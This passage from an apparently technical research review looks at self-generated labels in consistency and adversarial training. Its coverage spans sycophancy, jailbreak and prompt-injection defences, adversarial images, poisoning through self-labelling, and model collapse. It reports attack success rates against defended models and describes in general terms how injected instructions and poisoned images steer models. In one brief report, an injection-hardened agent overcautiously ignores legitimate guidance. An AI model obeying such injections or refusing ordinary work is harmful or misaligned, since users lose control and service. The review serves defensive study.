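The model's own answers did at least as well as stale ones in nearly every comparison. However, the sycophancy score counts every choice of the suggested answer, including ordinary mistakes. If Flash's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options in each MMLU question, it would pick the suggested one 11.2% of the time after training on stale answers and 3.6% after training on its own, without any sycophancy. This would explain 7.6 of the 7.8 points between the two versions of Flash. The same correction still leaves gaps of more than 9 points for Gemma 2 27B and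 Gemma 3 4B, so the advantage of training those models on their own answers is probably real.

Irpan and colleagues take these results as support for capability staleness. The 24-point loss on Flash fits that explanation, since GPT-3.5-Turbo was far weaker than Flash. The 8-point loss on Gemma 2 2B fits less well, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably at least as capable as that model. Target mismatch could explain this loss, as the answers came from another company's model with a different style and way of reasoning. The two sets of answers also differ in accuracy and in the guidelines behind them, and the experiment changes all of these factors together.

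MMLU is also related to the training data here, since both use multiple-choice questions. A model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to such questions may copy GPT-3.5-Turbo's mistakes, or its way of presenting a choice, and then score lower on other multiple-choice questions. That would be real harm, but it would not show a general loss of ability.

The jailbreak experiment took its stale answers from more closely related models, using Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model being trained refused the plain request but complied with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. Each figure below for jailbreaks and harmless requests is the average of two tests.

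| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed: untrained | Stale | Own | Harmless requests answered: untrained | Stale | Own | MMLU: stale | MMLU: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 11.3 | 27.0 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 95.1 | 76.6 | 91.2 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 93.8 | 85.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 | 85.4 |

Stale answers made the Gemma models safer but less helpful than their own answers did, while the reverse was true for Flash. In all three cases, the labeller that led to more refusals of harmful requests also seems to have led to more refusals of harmless ones. Gemma 2 may have passed on some of its caution, which would be specification staleness rather than a loss of ability. Before any of this training, Gemma 2 answered only 70% to 74% of the harmless requests in one of the tests, compared with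 90% to 93% for Gemma 3.

MMLU is a better test of capability staleness in this experiment because the training data contain only refusals. Training on stale answers lowered MMLU scores only 0.5 to 1.6 points more than training on the model's own answers. For Flash, the training itself may have mattered more than which model wrote the answers. Untrained Flash scored 90.3 in the sycophancy experiment. If the test was the same here, training on its own answers lowered its score by about 5 points, and training on stale answers lowered it by only half a point more.

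Irpan and colleagues call their evidence on capability staleness mixed and suggest a better experiment, in which two models with similar benchmark scores would each train on the other's answers to plain prompts. Any remaining harm could not come from a difference in ability, so it would point to style or some other target mismatch.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to exploit loopholes in its tasks, then trained it again on consistency labels to see whether the habit weakened. The habit weakened more when they replaced up to half of those labels with answers from the ordinary 8B-Instruct model, but answers from the stronger 70B-Instruct model made the training less effective. Neither replacement model had the induced habit, so the 70B model's greater ability evidently didn't help. The 8B-Instruct answers may have worked better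 because they came from a model closer to the one being trained, though Africa and Mani did not test that separately.

### Training on what the wrapped model would write

Like adversarial training on captions, BCT has the model practise continuing text that it would not have written when misled. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by having the current model answer the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the initial model, which gets the plain prompt, then scores each token. The penalty on token *t* is

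$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})$$

Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to open with agreement 80% of the time and with a refusal 20% of the time, while the frozen copy's probabilities are 1% and 99%. The penalty is ln 80, or 4.38, for agreement and −1.60 for refusal, so training discourages agreement and encourages refusal. The average penalty, 3.19, is the KL divergence of the current model from the frozen copy at the opening token. If the model agrees anyway, the frozen copy still scores the words that follow, so training also covers what to do after a bad opening.

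For sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of plain and wrapped questions. They measured how much more often the models chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when nobody did. The difference, which removes the ordinary mistakes that complicate the other score, averaged 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after on-policy consistency training.

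The jailbreak experiment used only 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing. Both methods stopped nearly all the fixed jailbreaks in the test set. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The first results column below shows the share of 83 requests on which the attacker succeeded. The other columns show accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and following instructions (IFEval).

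| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
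| | BCT | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

(The paper's text gives different figures for the attacks on BCT. It even uses 87% both for the share of attacks that BCT stopped and for the share that got through. The table above uses the paper's detailed results.)

On-policy training gave the better defence on both Qwen models and usually preserved more ability. But the degradation was larger than "minimal" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and the other two models each lost at least 12 on IFEval.

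The collapse of gpt-oss-20b under BCT is hard to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model's score of 3.5% suggests that it refused or failed to give a usable answer. If so, its perfect defence is weak evidence of robustness. Han and colleagues had seen a related failure in the sycophancy experiment, where badly formatted training examples taught the same model to skip its reasoning until the team filtered out those examples.

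The two methods differ in their training settings as well as in who writes the text. In the jailbreak experiment, BCT used a learning rate ten times as high and trained five to nine times on a single stored answer per request, while on-policy training sampled three to eight new answers each time. A high learning rate also increased forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, so BCT might have preserved more ability with a lower learning rate or fewer repetitions.

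In a third experiment, the frozen copy's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as the need for ventilation when using dry ice, and the model in training had to learn to mention the danger unprompted. On unfamiliar kinds of danger, on-policy training beat fine-tuning on stored answers for two of three models and matched it for the third.

### Does the text have to be new?

On-policy training also replaces one written answer with the frozen copy's probabilities as the training target, and this change alone might preserve ability. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) makes this change without generating new text during training. It defends agents, which are models that use software tools, against prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the agent processes. A frozen copy first completes the task without the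 injection. The model in training then learns to match the copy's probabilities at every token of that stored text, with and without the injection.

Dhouib and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on the same 5,000 examples, using Gemma-4-12B. On 500 unrelated, harmless questions, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.001 for their method, about 0.044 for fine-tuning and 0.029 for DPO. Both the targets and the loss differed between methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the targets. It does show that training on stored text can cause little drift if the targets are full probabilities and the training data includes clean inputs, where those targets keep the model close to its original behavior.

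In a standard test of agents, the success rate of injections fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 1 point. SecAlign++, an earlier defence, was equally robust but lost 7 points on ordinary tasks. SecAlign++ also takes its preferred answers from the original model, but it trains on them with DPO. Similar labels gave different results under different losses, as they did in the two versions of AdPO.

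### From wrappers to images

These experiments support part of the case for self-generated labels on images, because they show that a model can become much more resistant to manipulation by learning from its own clean answers. They are weaker evidence about adversarial images. The wrappers in both BCT and on-policy consistency training are readable text prepared before training, whereas adversarial training on images computes new pixel-level attacks as the model changes. Han and colleagues' trained attacker comes closer to this, but it is still limited to writing English.

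The plain answer is also a safer target for images than for text prompts, because a clean photograph's caption still fits the altered version, while a wrapper can contain information the model should respond to. Dhouib and colleagues found that agents trained to resist injections sometimes ignored legitimate guidance. One agent stopped and asked the user for a verification code it could have retrieved with its own tools.

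Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues trained a model on the wrapped prompts with human labels, although this would have been easy because the sycophancy questions come with correct answers. Neither team worked with images. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model's own captions work better than human ones.

Recent work does apply consistency training to images, though mostly with ordinary corruptions. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes NOPD, in which a model answers a question about an image altered by random noise, lower resolution or a change in brightness. The same model's probabilities for the clean image supply the targets. The experiments used 2,100 geometry problems and compared several kinds of training for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

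| Who writes the answers | Source of the targets | Geometry3K | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 33.7 | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| A 72B model | Its written answers | 37.0 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| A 72B model | Its probabilities | 37.3 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| The model in training | The 72B model's probabilities | 52.0 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| The model in training, given an altered image (NOPD) | Its own probabilities for the clean image | 53.7 | 75.8 | 63.2 |

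Training the smaller model on answers it wrote itself, with the 72B model still supplying the target probabilities, raised its Geometry3K score by about 15 points, though the direction of the KL divergence also changed. Replacing the 72B model's targets with the smaller model's own, and altering the images, made much less difference. But these scores measure visual reasoning, not resistance to attack.

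Researchers disagree about whether the labeller should change during training. NOPD worked best when the labeller always had the current weights. With a smaller model, it scored 80.4 on MathVista this way, compared with 76.9 with a frozen labeller. In *Vision-OPD* (2026), a method for teaching models to see fine details, accuracy fell to nearly zero with the current model as labeller, while a frozen copy worked well. The two methods differ in too many ways to identify what caused the conflicting results.

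In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only to give consistent answers to rephrased questions ended up giving every question the same answer. Adding a loss for accuracy fixed this. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) combines a separate frozen teacher with a penalty if the model's predictions change under mild noise and another if they stay the same when part of the image is hidden.

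*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) compares misleading words with random noise more directly, using audio models. It keeps each model's weights frozen and trains eight additional input vectors, with the model's answers to clean recordings as targets. For Qwen2.5-Omni on one benchmark, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 38% to 88% when the question contained a false hint, and from 39% to 76% when a voice in the recording spoke a wrong answer. Under random noise, it rose only from 81% to 85%. Accuracy under noise improved by 9.8 points, but accuracy on clean recordings improved by 9.2, so almost none of that gain was specific to noise. The noise was not designed to fool the model, and answers were already more consistent under it, which left less room for improvement. Still, the large gains in consistency were against misleading words, which are much closer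 to a text wrapper than to an adversarial image.

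## What happens when the model's own labels are wrong?

If a model misreads a clean photograph, training on its own label teaches it to misread the adversarial version in the same way. Its answers become more consistent but no more correct. Some kinds of wrong label do more harm than others, and the most common safeguard, keeping only the labels the model is most confident in, tends to miss the most harmful ones.

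### An error copied to the attacked image

Suppose, as an invented example, that a photograph shows a mule, the model takes it for a horse, and an attack makes the model answer "cow":

| | mule | horse | cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, *q* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean prediction, *p* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial prediction, *a* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient with a self-generated label, *a* − *p* | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
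| Gradient with human labels, *a* − *q* | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Training on either label lowers the probability of "cow". The human label raises the probability of "mule", while the self-generated label raises only that of "horse", because it omits the mismatch term *p* − *q*, which would have corrected the model's error here. If training succeeds, the model calls the animal a horse with or without the attack.

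Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images and, after training, gives the same answer under attack to 95 of them. If it gets the other five wrong under attack, and had answered four of those five correctly on clean images, then 76 of its answers under attack are right and 19 repeat an earlier mistake. The model is 95% consistent but 76% correct, and perfect consistency would raise its accuracy only to 80%.

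Training a model to copy its own clean answers does not correct its mistakes on clean images, and these make up more of its failures as it becomes more robust. With AdPO's encoder, LLaVA scored 73.6% on clean VQAv2 images and 52.3% under attack at 2/255. If the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one, 55% of the points missing under attack (26.4 of 47.7) were already missing on clean images. The same calculation gives 26% for the original encoder.

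Some copied errors may disappear when AdPO's encoder moves from the small model to LLaVA. Suppose the encoder represents a mule well, but the small language model tends to write "horse" anyway. Training could recover "horse" on the attacked image by restoring the clean image's features, and LLaVA might interpret those features correctly. But the loss depends only on the caption, so training could instead exaggerate whatever makes the small model write "horse". If the encoder itself confuses mules with horses, LLaVA inherits the confusion in either case.

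### Random mistakes, habits and omissions

Random labeling errors partly cancel out in training, as they did for the image classifiers. But if a model labels every mule a horse, the errors are consistent and don't cancel, so training on more photographs of mules only reinforces the mistake.

Untuned models often have systematic biases in their features and predictions. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents one of several methods for correcting them. An incomplete list of class names also causes systematic errors. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) points out that methods for training CLIP on its own labels usually assume the list is complete. If "mule" is missing, every photograph of a mule gets a wrong label.

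Captions add two more kinds of systematic error, because a model can mention an object that isn't there or leave out one that is. POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, can measure the two separately. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8% for LLaVA-1.5 when the absent objects are chosen at random. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that the model answered "no" for 27% of the objects that were present and "yes" for 6% of those that were absent. The second figure rose to 9% when the absent objects were ones that appear often across the whole set of photographs, as one would expect if the model partly guesses from what photographs usually contain.

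Omissions were therefore far more common than inventions in this test. An omission doesn't make a caption false, but it leaves part of the picture undefended. If a photograph is labelled "A dog on a beach", the caption loss doesn't directly penalise an attack that hides the dog's red collar.

About a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on AMBER contained a hallucination, so questions about single objects may understate the problem in longer text. AdPO's labeller has a much smaller language model, with 450 million parameters. The nearest comparison is *TinyLLaVA* (2024), which reports POPE scores between 85.4 and 86.8 for models with language parts of 1.1 to 2.7 billion parameters. Size made little difference within that range, but the labeller is well below it. These figures are for models of the generation that AdPO mainly used, not the best open models of 2026.

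### Confirmation bias

When a model trains on its own wrong label, it can become more confident in the mistake, and that confidence can then count as evidence that the label was right. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Greedy decoding and keeping only the most confident labels both add to it by strengthening the model's first choice.

*Collaborative Learning for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) directly measured models' certainty about wrong labels, though on laser scans rather than with a vision-language model. When several models trained on each other's labels in the standard way, this certainty rose steadily. The paper's method, in which each model applies its own confidence threshold, lowered the certainty.

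For CLIP, the evidence comes from accuracy after training. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Vision-Language Models in a Human-Annotation-Free Manner*, compared their method, CoFT, with five earlier ways of training CLIP on its own labels. None of the methods used human labels for the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Nine datasets | Pets | Cars | Aircraft |
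|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | 64.9 | 86.0 | 66.5 | 25.1 |
| UPL | 68.4 | 90.4 | 66.2 | 23.7 |
| GRIP | 65.9 | 91.7 | 60.8 | 10.1 |
| CPL | 65.6 | 90.1 | 58.2 | 22.9 |
| LaFTer | 64.2 | 87.0 | 60.8 | 20.9 |
| IFPL | 63.1 | 89.4 | 50.6 | 23.1 |
| CoFT | 75.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 29.5 |

All five earlier methods raised accuracy on pet breeds, where CLIP was usually right to begin with, and lowered it on car and aircraft models. GRIP lost more than half of its accuracy on aircraft. Self-training seems to help most where a model is already accurate, but starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on satellite images, where CLIP began at 48.8%, three of the five methods raised accuracy and two lowered it.

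Roy and Etemad (2025), in *SelfPrompt*, tracked the accuracy of CPL's labels as it relabelled the aircraft photographs over ten rounds. The accuracy began to drop after the third round.

### Why confidence is a poor filter

The possible safeguards catch different mistakes:

| Safeguard | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Hesitant guesses | Confident errors, omissions | Loses hard images |
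| Agreement across samples or views | Random slips | Habits that recur every time | Several answers per image; loses rarely mentioned details |
| Check by another model | Errors the two models don't share | Shared errors | A second model to run |
| Small share of human labels | Consistent confusions, missing knowledge | Whatever the sample does not cover | Annotation |
| Human captions reworded by the model | Inventions and omissions | Errors the rewording puts back | A human caption for each image |

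A confidence threshold is the most common filter and takes the fewest resources. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, the model labels 60 easy ones correctly with high confidence. It labels 25 hard ones with low confidence and gets 15 of them right. The remaining 15 photographs show a breed that it always mislabels with high confidence. A strict threshold removes the 25 hard photographs, which lowers the error rate from 25% to 20% but also discards 15 correct labels. All the errors that remain are in photographs of the mislabeled breed.

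Adversarial training may need the photographs that are hard for the model to label. The model's top two answers for such a photograph are usually nearly tied, so a small change to the image can switch its answer. An easy photograph can often be changed more before the answer switches. But the model's labels are also least reliable on the hard photographs, so a developer can't keep them all without a better way to check the labels.

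The measured gains from thresholds are small. *CARPRT* (2026), which uses CLIP's own labels to weight each text prompt, tested two thresholds on six datasets. The looser one kept between 77% and 98% of the images in each dataset, and the stricter one kept between 15% and 60%. Average accuracy was 66.3% with the looser threshold and rose to 66.5% with the stricter one, with a gain of 3.4 points on satellite images and a loss of 1.1 on food. *VIOLA* (2026), which labels videos with the help of a few expert examples, discards even more, keeping only the most confident 5% of labels.

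A caption's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so filtering by it favours short captions, which are likely to leave more out. For example, a 6-token caption with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.26, while a 20-token caption with 0.9 per token scores 0.12.

In *Making the Most of What You Have*, Zhang, Miech and colleagues (2023) adapted Flamingo-3B, a vision-language model, to a task with a few human labels, had it label 10,000 more images and then trained the original model on both sets. On COCO, keeping the captions with the highest likelihood gave worse results than choosing captions at random, which they attribute to likelihood favouring short captions. Across captioning, classification and question answering, results improved when they kept the top 70% of labels instead of the top 10%. Their explanation is that many of the less confident labels were correct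 and gave the model something new to learn.

Another option is to keep the uncertain images but label them less specifically. SelfPrompt gives each one several candidate classes and uses a loss that is lowest when the model divides its probability equally among them. "Mule" can then remain a candidate when the model's first guess is "horse". *FedBST* (2026) likewise adds a separate loss term for the images that a confidence filter would leave out. Both methods are hard to apply to captions, which have no short list of alternatives.

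### Agreement and checks by another model

A developer can have the model caption an image several times and keep only the details that recur, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Suppose the model mentions a rider who isn't there in 90% of its captions for a photograph, a real but minor detail in 60%, and a particular random mistake in 10%. Requiring a detail to appear in at least three of five independent captions keeps the random mistake less than 1% of the time, the real detail 68% of the time and the invented rider 99% of the time. Requiring all five captions to agree is worse, because it keeps the rider 59% of the time and the real detail only 8%.

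Checking whether a model gives altered copies of an image the same label also misses errors that the model repeats across the copies. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) therefore combines several safeguards. It selects labels by how far the model's score for its first choice exceeds its score for the second, balances the selection across classes, and uses a slowly changing copy of the model to supply targets for more heavily altered images. Balancing the classes stops the model from training mostly on the classes it predicts most often, but it doesn't check whether the labels within a class are right.

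A second model can catch a model's recurring labeling errors if it doesn't make the same ones. CoFT trains two copies of CLIP, each of which learns two texts for every class. The first should match images that belong to the class, and the second should match images wrongly given its label. When one copy labels an image, the other accepts the label only if the image is closer to the first text than to the second. CoFT averaged 75.5%, 7.1 points above the best of the five earlier methods.

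It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the cross-check, because CoFT also retrains the whole image encoder, and Wang, Meng and colleagues report no run that leaves out only the check. The check may well be weak against systematic errors, because both copies start from the same CLIP and learn from its most confident labels. They are also trained on artificial mistakes in which the wrong class is picked at random, so a copy that has learnt to reject "tractor" for a horse may still accept "horse" for a mule.

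Filtering a model's labels may not help much if the filter shares the model's errors. Zhang, Miech and colleagues scored Flamingo's labels with a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. Stricter filtering by this score gave better captions on COCO but no significant gain on ImageNet or VQAv2. The researchers think the lack of gain may be because the two models' image encoders had learnt from the same data and so tended to agree.

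A checker can also restore discarded labels. In *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026), a CLIP model labels each region of an image, and the method drops the low-scoring regions. A captioning model, BLIP-2, then describes regions in words, and the method adds back some of the regions it dropped. But the same CLIP model matches those descriptions to class names, so the second check is only partly independent of the first.

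The labels can also come from a stronger model than the one being trained. When a larger CLIP did the first stage of CoFT's labelling, the smaller CLIP reached an average accuracy of 79.1% instead of 75.5%, and 36.9% instead of 29.5% on aircraft.

### A few human labels

Two separate sets of results suggest that a few human labels can make self-generated ones much more useful. Roy and Etemad tested GRIP and CPL with two human labels per class, on 13 datasets that include all nine in the CoFT comparison. Averaging their figures over those nine gives these gains over untrained CLIP:

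| Training | No human labels | Two human labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone (CoOp) | – | 4.7 points |
| GRIP | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| CPL | 0.7 | 13.7 |

Both methods gained more from combining human labels with the model's own than from using either kind alone. But the two columns come from different teams, and Roy and Etemad used a different version of CLIP, which started about 7 points lower and so had more room to improve. Their own method gives its first labels to images that lie close to a human-labelled one, instead of relying on CLIP's guesses. It reached 76.1% on all 13 datasets, compared with 71.4% for CPL.

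The choice of images for people to label matters too. When Roy and Etemad replaced randomly chosen images with a varied selection that left out CLIP's most and least confident cases, SelfPrompt rose from 76.1% to 79.3% with the same number of human labels. (Their largest advertised gain, 11.8 points with one label per class, appears to compare SelfPrompt on selected images with CPL on random ones.)

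The need for human labels varied by task in the Flamingo experiments. On ImageNet, training on self-generated labels alone gave 70.7% accuracy, human labels alone (one per class) gave 75.9%, and a mixture gave 76.2%. On COCO, the model scored 105.1 when trained only on its own captions, 98.2 when trained only on ten human captions, and 105.4 when trained on both. The labeller had already learnt from those ten captions, so the self-generated captions also depended on human labels.

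Human labels can also be worse than a model's. CIFAR-100N is a collection of small photographs with crowd-sourced labels, about 40% of which are wrong. Wang, Meng and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy after ordinary training on those labels and 79.4% for CoFT, which did not use them.

Liu and colleagues say that AdPO could also use labelled images, but they don't test this. For captions, the more natural remedy may be to have the model reword what a human wrote, which worked for text. The new caption would keep the annotator's "mule" but not the annotator's phrasing. However, this method needs a human caption for every image, so it loses the main practical advantage of self-generated labels, and the model may still change "mule" back to "horse" while rewording.

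### Images from an attacker

In a poisoning attack, someone adds a few harmful examples to the training data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes the aim as changing the model's output for particular inputs while keeping its behavior normal on everything else. Usually the attacker has to supply both an image and a false caption. When the model writes its own labels, the image may be enough. If the image is adversarial when the developer collects it, the model treats it as clean, writes the text the attacker wanted and then trains on that text. Adversarial training would then teach the model to keep producing that text when the image changes slightly.

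The targeted attacks on LLaVA showed that undefended models are easy enough to steer for wrong labels from adversarial images to be a realistic concern. Filtering out low-confidence labels offers little protection, because a model can be highly confident in its wrong answers to these images. A person captioning the same photograph would probably not notice the alteration and would describe what it shows, so human labels have a clear advantage here. Whether a different model would be fooled depends on how well the attack carries over to it.

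A model that labels its own images during training should become harder to fool as its robustness grows, while a frozen copy stays as vulnerable as it was at the start. AdPO's experiments used ImageNet, a fixed and well-known collection. The risk is greater when training on new, unlabelled images, which is the use Liu and colleagues recommend for the method. Developers can reduce the risk by controlling where images come from and by having an independently trained model check the captions. How many poisoned images an attacker would need, and how far the damage would spread, are still open questions for this kind of training.

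### Correctness as well as consistency

A test that compares the model's answer under attack with its answer on the clean image counts a copied error as a success, and can count an improvement as a failure. In an example from the April 2025 version of *AdPO*, LLaVA described a clean photograph as "A tray with a sandwich and french fries." Under attack, with AdPO's encoder, it wrote "A plate of food with a sandwich, fries, and a salad." The salad is either a detail the first caption left out or something the model invented, and the only way to tell is to compare the caption with the photograph or with what people wrote about it.

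Liu and colleagues scored AdPO against human captions and answers, but a single score under attack doesn't separate copied errors from errors that the attack caused. An experimenter could separate them by sorting the test questions by whether the model answers them correctly on clean images, then counting how often it repeats the same wrong answer under attack. POPE results would be more informative with precision and recall reported separately, on both clean and attacked images. F1 stays the same if precision and recall swap values, so it can't distinguish a model that invents objects from one that overlooks them.

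Developers can also check the labels before training. *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026) compared CLIP's labels for people's visible attributes with human annotations and found that 84.2% were correct on average. The paper also cites the model's high confidence on another collection as evidence that its labels are reliable, but this is weaker evidence because a model can have high confidence in wrong labels. For captions, people could check a random sample and record invented details and omissions separately. If 35% of 400 sampled captions contained an invented object, the margin of error would be about 5 points, which is precise enough to tell whether the labels need correcting before adversarial training.

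## Do errors build up when the model is relabelled and retrained repeatedly?

Errors can build up, depending on what stays fixed from one round to the next. The model labels a set of images, trains on those labels and then labels the same images again. A mistake it learnt in one round can reappear in the next round's labels, and an answer it has stopped giving will be missing from them.

### How a correct answer disappears

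Suppose a model captions photographs of mules and writes "mule" 5% of the time and "horse" the rest. In each round it writes 20 captions, and the next version of the model reproduces their proportions exactly. The chance that none of the 20 contains "mule" is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If that happens, neither the next version nor any later one will write "mule". Otherwise, the word's new share might be 5%, 10% or 15%, and the next version writes its 20 captions with that probability of using "mule" in each.

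| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "mule" has disappeared | 36% | 52% | 61% | 67% | 72% |

Eventually only one word remains, and in 95% of runs it is "horse". The process does not favour wrong answers. In the other 5% of runs the remaining word is "mule", so the average share of "mule" over many runs stays at 5%. Rare answers disappear because a small sample can miss them, and a model retrained on that sample never produces them again.

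Captions lose variety more slowly when the model writes more of them each round. If *p* is the share of captions that say "mule", the product *p*(1 − *p*) measures variety, and with *N* captions per round it is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* each round. It halves in about 14 rounds with 20 captions and in nearly 700 with 1,000. Voting speeds up the loss. If a developer samples five captions per photograph and keeps the most common word, "mule" wins about 0.1% of the time and nearly disappears after one round.

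### Replacing real data or adding to it

Model collapse is the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own output. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, credit the term to Shumailov and colleagues. Shumailov and colleagues described a loop in 2024 in which generated data replaced real data and the language models' vocabulary shrank. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found no collapse when they kept the real data and added each round's generated data to it.

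A short calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Take any measurable feature of the captions, such as their average length, and suppose that each new batch misses the model's true average by a random error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after ten batches the variance is 10*v*. If the developer keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/*t* of the data in round *t*, so the overall average $m_t$ changes by a *t*th of the new error $\epsilon_t$:

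$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon_t}{t}$$

The variance is then *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is 1.55*v* after ten batches and never exceeds 1.65*v*.

Keeping old data works less well against an error that always goes in the same direction. Suppose the first batch is real and each generated batch is one word shorter than the model's training average. After nine generated batches, the average training caption is nine words shorter if each batch replaced the last, and 1.9 words shorter if the developer kept them all. Even the smaller figure keeps growing slowly for as long as the loop runs. Greedy decoding could cause this kind of error, since it always picks the most probable next token. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated data by random sampling in all their experiments and left deterministic generation to future work.

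The two results don't contradict each other, because they are about different training loops. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on the more practical problem of how to keep errors from building up when there are few or no real labels to retain. Self-generated captions raise this problem. The photographs are real in every round, but no human wrote the captions, so the closest substitute for real labels is the original model's first set of captions.

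### Ten rounds of captioning

In each of ten rounds, Hu and colleagues had BLIP-2, a captioning model, caption the same 1,000 photographs from COCO, then trained it on those captions. For comparison, they trained it for as long on human captions, and on the captions it had written before the first round.

They measured quality with BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human captions and runs from 0 to 1. After ten rounds, the score was 0.017 with relabelling in every round and 0.039 with the original model's captions throughout. Both scores are very low, in large part because BLIP-2's own captions were much longer than COCO's. This produced a large gap from training on human captions after a single round, before any repetition. The effect of repeated relabelling is the difference between the two scores.

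The captions became more varied, whereas text-only models had become less varied. By the tenth round, the relabelled model used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images than the model trained on human captions, and about 100 more than the one trained on fixed captions. Its sentences also became less grammatical. Hu and colleagues suggest that varied images make the captions more varied. The mule example leaves out this effect because it assumes that the next model copies the proportions exactly, whereas a real network also gives some probability to words it has not seen in training.

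The content of the captions began to worsen later than their wording did. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words, rose until the fifth round and then fell. A CLIP-based score of how well a caption matches its image peaked in the third round. A few rounds of relabelling may therefore do little harm, or even help. The later decline is partly ordinary overfitting to 1,000 photographs, since some of it also occurred when the model was trained on human captions.

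The same team ran a parallel loop on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and tried several remedies on both. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training, after ten rounds | Captions (BLEU-4, higher is better) | Images (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| New labels or images from the current model | 0.017 | 253.2 |
| Original model's output throughout | 0.039 | 242.1 |
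| Output of a different, frozen model mixed in | 0.071 | 194.2 |
| A frozen model of the other kind renews the inputs | 0.032 | 223.1 |
| Both kinds of model train on each other's output | 0.009 | 312.5 |

In the fourth row, a frozen image generator draws new pictures for BLIP-2's captions, or a frozen captioner describes Stable Diffusion's pictures. The margins of error for the captions are wide (0.017 ± 0.012 against 0.032 ± 0.018), so this remedy may not have helped BLIP-2. The pattern across both columns is more convincing, since adding a frozen model helped in both, while adding one that is retrained along with the first made things worse. The best remedy in both columns was another model's output, which counts as an other-model label rather than a self-generated one.

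### When agreement becomes the reward

Many self-training loops use reinforcement learning and reward the model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. If the majority answer *m* has probability $p_m$, the expected reward is $p_m$, and its gradient for the score of each answer is

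$$\frac{\partial p_m}{\partial z_m} = p_m(1 - p_m), \qquad \frac{\partial p_m}{\partial z_k} = -p_m\,p_k \quad (k \neq m)$$

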